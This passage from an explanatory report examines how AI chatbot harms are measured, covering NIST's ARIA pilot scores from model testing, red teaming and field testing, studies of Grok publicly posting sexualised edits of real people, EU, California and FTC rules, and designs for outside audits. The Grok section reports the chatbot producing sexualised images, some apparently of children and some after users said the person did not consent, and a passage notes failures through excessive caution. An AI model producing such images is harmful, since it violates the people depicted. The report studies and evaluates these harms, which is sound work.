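- TV Spoilers, in which the application must discuss a series without giving away the plot, stands in for leaks of private or dangerous information.
- Meal Planner, in which it must respect dietary needs, stands in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
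- Pathfinder, in which it must give accurate travel advice, stands in for confident falsehoods.

Any US resident aged 18 or over could sign up for the red teaming, which took place online in September and October 2024. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. The field testers received the same scenarios framed as everyday tasks, such as planning a meal around their own diet. Afterwards they answered questions, including how likely they were to cook the meal, which researchers could not have learned from chat logs.

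*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST scores an application. Annotators answer questions about each conversation, and testers rate their own experience. NIST converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and combines them step by step into one score for each of three kinds of test. The application's overall score is the highest of the three. NIST (2025) published example results.

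| Score out of 10 | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Rule-breaking only, red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Rule-breaking only, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

The overall scores can't be used to rank the applications, because each application had a different task, each score comes from a different kind of test, and the scores are given without a margin of error. Application C's 6.30 comes from model testing, for which NIST lists only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

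Application B apparently did worse with ordinary users than with attackers, though its field testers mainly complained that it was unhelpful and incomplete, and their score for whether it had revealed spoilers was zero. The result also depends on NIST's use of the median of the field testers' five ratings, which was 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the field-testing score to 3.46, just below red teaming's 3.55.

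The last two rows are more comparable, because both use the annotators' answers to the same question about broken rules. All three applications scored worse under attack, but by less than a factor of two. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts produced failure rates dozens to more than a thousand times as high as those in real use. ARIA's gap is probably so small because every field tester had a task involving the rule in question, whereas most chatbot users never ask about a TV series. Field testing therefore estimates how often an application fails when an ordinary user brings it a particular task, not how many users bring that task.

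ARIA also counts a rule as broken if the application withholds something it should have said, so some of these failures are excessive caution. In 111 of the 741 cases where the annotators answered the question, they could not tell whether the application had broken the rule.

NIST wrote in an early overview that a large number of field-test interactions could show "whether, how often, and for whom" an application did good or harm. The user ratings behind the pilot's published scores came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Even if all 19 field testers had used the same application without harm, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as 15% of users. The pilot showed that the three tests can be run together, but it was far too small to measure a rare harm.

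For people who want to run such evaluations, NIST lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated September 18, 2026, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. Comments on that draft closed on October 6. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme, so a good score doesn't mean that NIST has approved a product.

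### Images that Grok posted in public

Some chatbots post their output publicly. Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results. Outsiders could therefore draw a random sample of real output without the company's help.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It classified about 65% of the sample as sexualised, including 101 images that appeared to show children. This implies that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in total, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

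The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualised images has a small sampling error, about 30,000 in either direction. Its estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualised image matters far more than sampling error. The New York Times examined a similar period and estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, while the Center also included men and children. The Center did not separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok had invented from a written description, so the 3 million is not a count of victims.

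In January 2026 X restricted Grok's image-editing feature to paying users, then announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Reuters tested this later that month by having reporters upload photographs of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, including cases where the reporter had said the person did not consent. The company replied "Legacy Media Lies", its standard response to journalists.

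Reuters also found that Grok's public account was posting far fewer of the images. A second sample of public posts would have suggested that the problem was largely solved, even though the tests showed that the chatbot still made such images in private. But the tests can't show how many people were still asking for them.

### What the law makes companies measure

Three sets of rules cover parts of this subject, and none of them requires a company to publish the prevalence of policy violations.

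| Rule | Adversarial testing | Monitoring after release | Published counts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Required for the most powerful models | Yes, including reports of serious incidents to regulators | None | Duties since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | Not required | A protocol for suicidal users | Crisis referrals per year | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 |
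| US Federal Trade Commission orders to seven companies | Companies must describe what they do | Companies must describe what they do | None | Issued in September 2025 |

The EU's AI Act imposes the duty to carry out and document adversarial testing, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. The code adds details such as when a company should bring in independent evaluators. It focuses mainly on large-scale dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a company could follow it without measuring how often its chatbot engages in sexual role-play with teenagers.

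From July 2027, California will require companion-chatbot companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The count will be public but hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the company has more users, or because its filter has become more sensitive. It also omits conversations where the chatbot should have made a referral and didn't. Researchers can't use it to estimate either the share of messages that show distress or the share of those that the chatbot answers badly, both of which appear in the earlier calculation. The count would be much more useful if companies also reported their number of users and their filter's sensitivity.

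The Federal Trade Commission asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, both before and after release. Their answers could fill many of the gaps described above, but they go to the commission, and the public may not see a summary for years. The commission sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

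### Checking a company's figures without publishing its logs

Companies have good reason to withhold their logs, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and nobody can undo a leak. De-identification doesn't solve this problem. Heavy redaction can make the logs unusable, as it did at first in the publishers' case, and lighter redaction is more likely to expose someone.

Researchers reply that nobody can check a rate if the company alone chooses the definition, the sample and the grader. That is also true, and Meta's 0.02% is one such rate. But Meta could have published its definition and its grader's error rates without revealing anything teenagers wrote, so privacy doesn't explain why it left them out.

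The company could compromise by running an outsider's grader on its own systems and releasing only the totals. Anthropic's 2026 pilot did this in part, using outsiders' questions but Anthropic's own models as graders.

1. The outsider writes the definition, the grader and the sampling rule, and files them publicly before seeing any results.
2. The company runs the grader on a random sample of real responses and on a set of confirmed violations from adversarial tests. The second set gives an estimate of the grader's sensitivity.
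3. A few vetted reviewers, bound to secrecy, read some of the flagged responses on the company's premises. This gives the precision.
4. The company releases the flagged share, the precision and the sensitivity, with a little random noise to protect individuals.

With the figures from the earlier example, a sample of a million responses would produce about 1,180 flags. The reviewers would read perhaps 300 of them, a far smaller intrusion than giving 20 million conversations to opposing lawyers.

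The outsider would still have to trust that the company drew the sample honestly, though test accounts could partly check this. If researchers held 10,000 scripted conversations during the sampling period and the company sampled 1% of all conversations as agreed, about 100 of the scripted ones should appear in the sample. If only 20 did, something would have gone wrong. The check works only if the company neither recognises the accounts nor closes them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies commit to a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test their products in good faith.

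Researchers could also bypass the company by recruiting a panel, as television ratings firms do. They would choose people at random and ask for all their chatbot conversations, not just the ones they feel like sharing. If OpenAI's 0.15% figure is right, a panel of 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users should include about 15 who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Finding 15 would put the true share between about 0.08% and 0.25%, which is precise enough to detect an error of a factor of three. Getting consent would be the greatest difficulty, because people who have confided something painful to a chatbot may be the least willing to join.
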